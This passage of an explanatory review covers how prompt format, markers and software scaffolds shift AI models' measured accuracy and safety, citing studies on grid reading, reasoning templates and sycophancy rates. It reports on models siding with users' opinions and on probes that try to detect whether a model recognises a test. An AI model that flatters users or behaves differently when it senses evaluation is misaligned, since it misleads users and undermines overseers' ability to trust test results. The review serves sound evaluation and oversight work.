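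Feng and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to look for red circles because an existing benchmark mostly uses them. If so, a gain from red markers would partly reflect familiarity with that style. An overseer could check this by repeating the test with markers of several colours and sizes before attributing the gain to marking in general.

### Filled squares and text

Yuval Levental made a larger change to an image's appearance in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (February 2026). Levental asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to copy out fifteen 15×15 grids. One version showed filled cells as black squares, and the other used # for filled cells and a full stop for empty ones. Both versions were images, so the models had to recognise the characters from pixels.

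The F1 score for filled cells, which penalises both missed cells and invented ones, was 83% for Claude, 84% for ChatGPT and 63% for Gemini with characters. It fell to 30%, 39% and 29% with squares. About 27% of all cells were filled, so marking every cell as filled would score about 42%. Adding grid lines to the squares raised Claude's score by only 3 points.

Levental then put a small "1" inside each black square and a "0" inside each white one, and tested three of the grids. The table shows F1 scores without these labels (approximate) and with them.

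| Model | Sparse grid | Medium grid | Dense grid | All three, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 → 100 | 30 → 65 | 20 → 82 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 68 → 100 | 15 → 88 | 10 → 80 | 85.7 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 44 → 60 | 30 → 52 | 30 → 48 | 51.1 |

ChatGPT scored higher with labels on all three grids, so these figures don't support Levental's conclusion that the labels hurt it. But it gained much less than the other models, and it scored higher still (73.7%) when the image used typed square characters (□ and ■) instead. Claude and Gemini did better with the labels than with the typed squares.

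Levental suggests that the models locate things more accurately when they can read them as text, and that text on a dark background may interfere with ChatGPT's processing. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and it had only one trial per condition, run through public web interfaces that may have compressed the images. ChatGPT's result could therefore come from the contrast or size of the labels rather than a lasting difference between the models.

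Each label also gives the value of its cell, so a model can read the answer instead of judging whether the square is black. Printing a coordinate in every cell would show more clearly whether text helps a model keep its place.

### The same instructions in two models

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) found that reasoning instructions could help one model and harm another. The questions came from Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose where to set up along a line and then choose their prices. A typical question was how prices would change if transport became more expensive. GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, answered eight questions under each set of instructions. GPT-5.2 scored the reasoning and conclusions from 0 to 10.

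Without extra instructions, the models averaged 6.25 and 6.55. The table shows the change from those scores.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value for the difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a framework and commit to it | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.040 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 | 0.088 |
| State principles, make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 | 0.002 |
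| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 | 0.038 |

Singh argues that GPT-5-mini already deliberates before answering, so an imposed commitment interferes with its reasoning. A comparison of two models can't establish this, since they also differ in training and general ability. Of the four comparisons, only the one with a p-value of 0.002 remains significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The study is good evidence that the effect of the three-stage template varies between models, but weaker evidence about why.

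The effect also depended on the question. Telling GPT-5-mini to commit to a framework lowered its score on seven questions but raised it from 4.22 to 5.16 on the eighth, which asked it to identify the type of transport cost from market shares. Without the instruction, its reasoning on that question scored 5.89 and its conclusions 3.56. Singh describes the model as diagnosing the problem correctly and then choosing the wrong category, an error that an overseer who read only the diagnosis would have missed. Committing early may have stopped the model from drifting away from its diagnosis.

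A gain can also disappear as models improve or as tasks differ more from the material used to build the scaffold. *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* tests "skill cards", short procedures distilled from earlier solutions and retrieved to help with new mathematics problems. The cards added 10.4 points for GPT-4o mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and an unreliable 0.6 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers removed the exact source cards, the gains did not persist, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.6 points lower than with no cards. The cards had therefore not given the models a method that carried over reliably.

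### Answer format and measured safety

Format can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 220 matched questions, once with answer options and once without. On questions that test for social bias, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% with options to 99.2% without them. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 79.3% to 85.0%. But accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

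The largest change was in sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's opinion. The table shows how often each model resisted.

| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

A program extracted the letters chosen in the multiple-choice version, while another model judged the free answers, so the gaps may come partly from the scoring. Gringras does not claim that the models became safer. But someone choosing the least sycophantic model would pick GPT-5.2 based on the scores with answer options and Claude based on the scores without them. If a company required models to resist sycophancy at least half the time, only GPT-5.2 would pass with options, while GPT-5.2, Claude and Mistral would all pass without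 them.

Gringras's main experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models, changed the software around the model, which is an agent scaffold rather than an input scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) finds that such software can move a model's accuracy by up to 28 points. One of Gringras's designs, "map-reduce", also changed the input. It split each question into subquestions, sent them to separate model calls and merged the results. This lowered the average share of safe answers by 7.3 points, while two designs that kept the question whole lowered it by less than 1 point each.

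In the logs, map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before sending the subquestions to separate calls. Gringras put the options back in a test of 200 questions per model. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4.

In the first version of the paper, from February, Gringras concluded that the loss reflected a mismatch between the test and the software, not a failure of alignment. The October revision is more cautious. Restoring the options also changed the prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of worse reasoning.

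Averages hid large changes here as well. Under map-reduce, Claude's rate of resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, while the average across five models changed by only 0.4. On a control set of factual questions, 31% of answers switched between right and wrong, although average accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

### Testing in one format and deploying in another

An overseer should therefore treat a safety score as a result for one model in one format. If users will ask open questions, a test with lettered options may rank the candidate models wrongly. If software will split up a request, the overseer needs to log what each call receives, because a test of the original prompt wouldn't reveal that the options had gone missing. Running the same questions in both formats directly estimates the gap. Both formats should be scored the same way where possible, and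 people should check a sample of the scores. In Gringras's study, replacing the model judge with a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Inspecting activations doesn't avoid the problem. Some researchers train linear probes to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that test prompts usually look like benchmarks, so a probe can succeed by recognising the format. The probes failed to generalise to prompts rewritten so that format no longer matched context. An overseer who relied on such a probe might conclude that a model had stopped noticing tests when only the format had changed.

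This failure may be avoidable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that training on paired examples, in which format and context vary separately, recovers a genuine signal about context. The same approach could help with other probes. For example, a probe for object count could be trained on images with and without printed numbers.

### When sensitivity is useful

Sensitivity can help an overseer, because errors that change with the scaffold may show where a model fails. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's predictions change when they reword the prompt. Their measure doesn't require the correct answers, which an overseer often lacks. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites evidence that such measures help identify hard cases, and that models tend to be more stable when more confident. An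 overseer could ask each question in several ways and refer the ones whose answers change to a person.

Measuring accuracy alone would miss some of these changes. *POSIX* (2024) distinguishes a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Suppose an overseer tests two models on an image of nine triangles, using four marker styles. One model answers 8 every time, and the other answers 6, 10, 7 and 8. Both score zero with every style, so their accuracy doesn't change. But the first may be missing the same triangle each time, while the second may be losing count in a way that depends on the marks.

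A changed answer helps locate a fault only if the error shifts in the way a specific mistake would cause. For example, the blank margin on puzzle boards often shifted the models' start and exit points by exactly one step. In the grid experiment, the models had to write out the same grid whether the image showed squares or characters, so output length can't explain the gap between the two, and the difficulty must depend on what the models had to recognise.

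Gringras's sycophancy gap is harder to interpret because the scoring changed along with the format. Singh's averages show that some instructions lowered scores, but not which step went wrong. In cases like these, sensitivity to the prompt is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause. Rerunning the unchanged prompt is a necessary control because some answers vary between runs anyway.

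An answer that changes with the colour of a marker gives an overseer a reason to doubt it, but an answer that stays the same still needs checking. The worst wording for a model is often unpredictable, according to work cited in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, so testing a handful of variants may miss it. A model can also be wrong in the same way every time, as many were when researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions.
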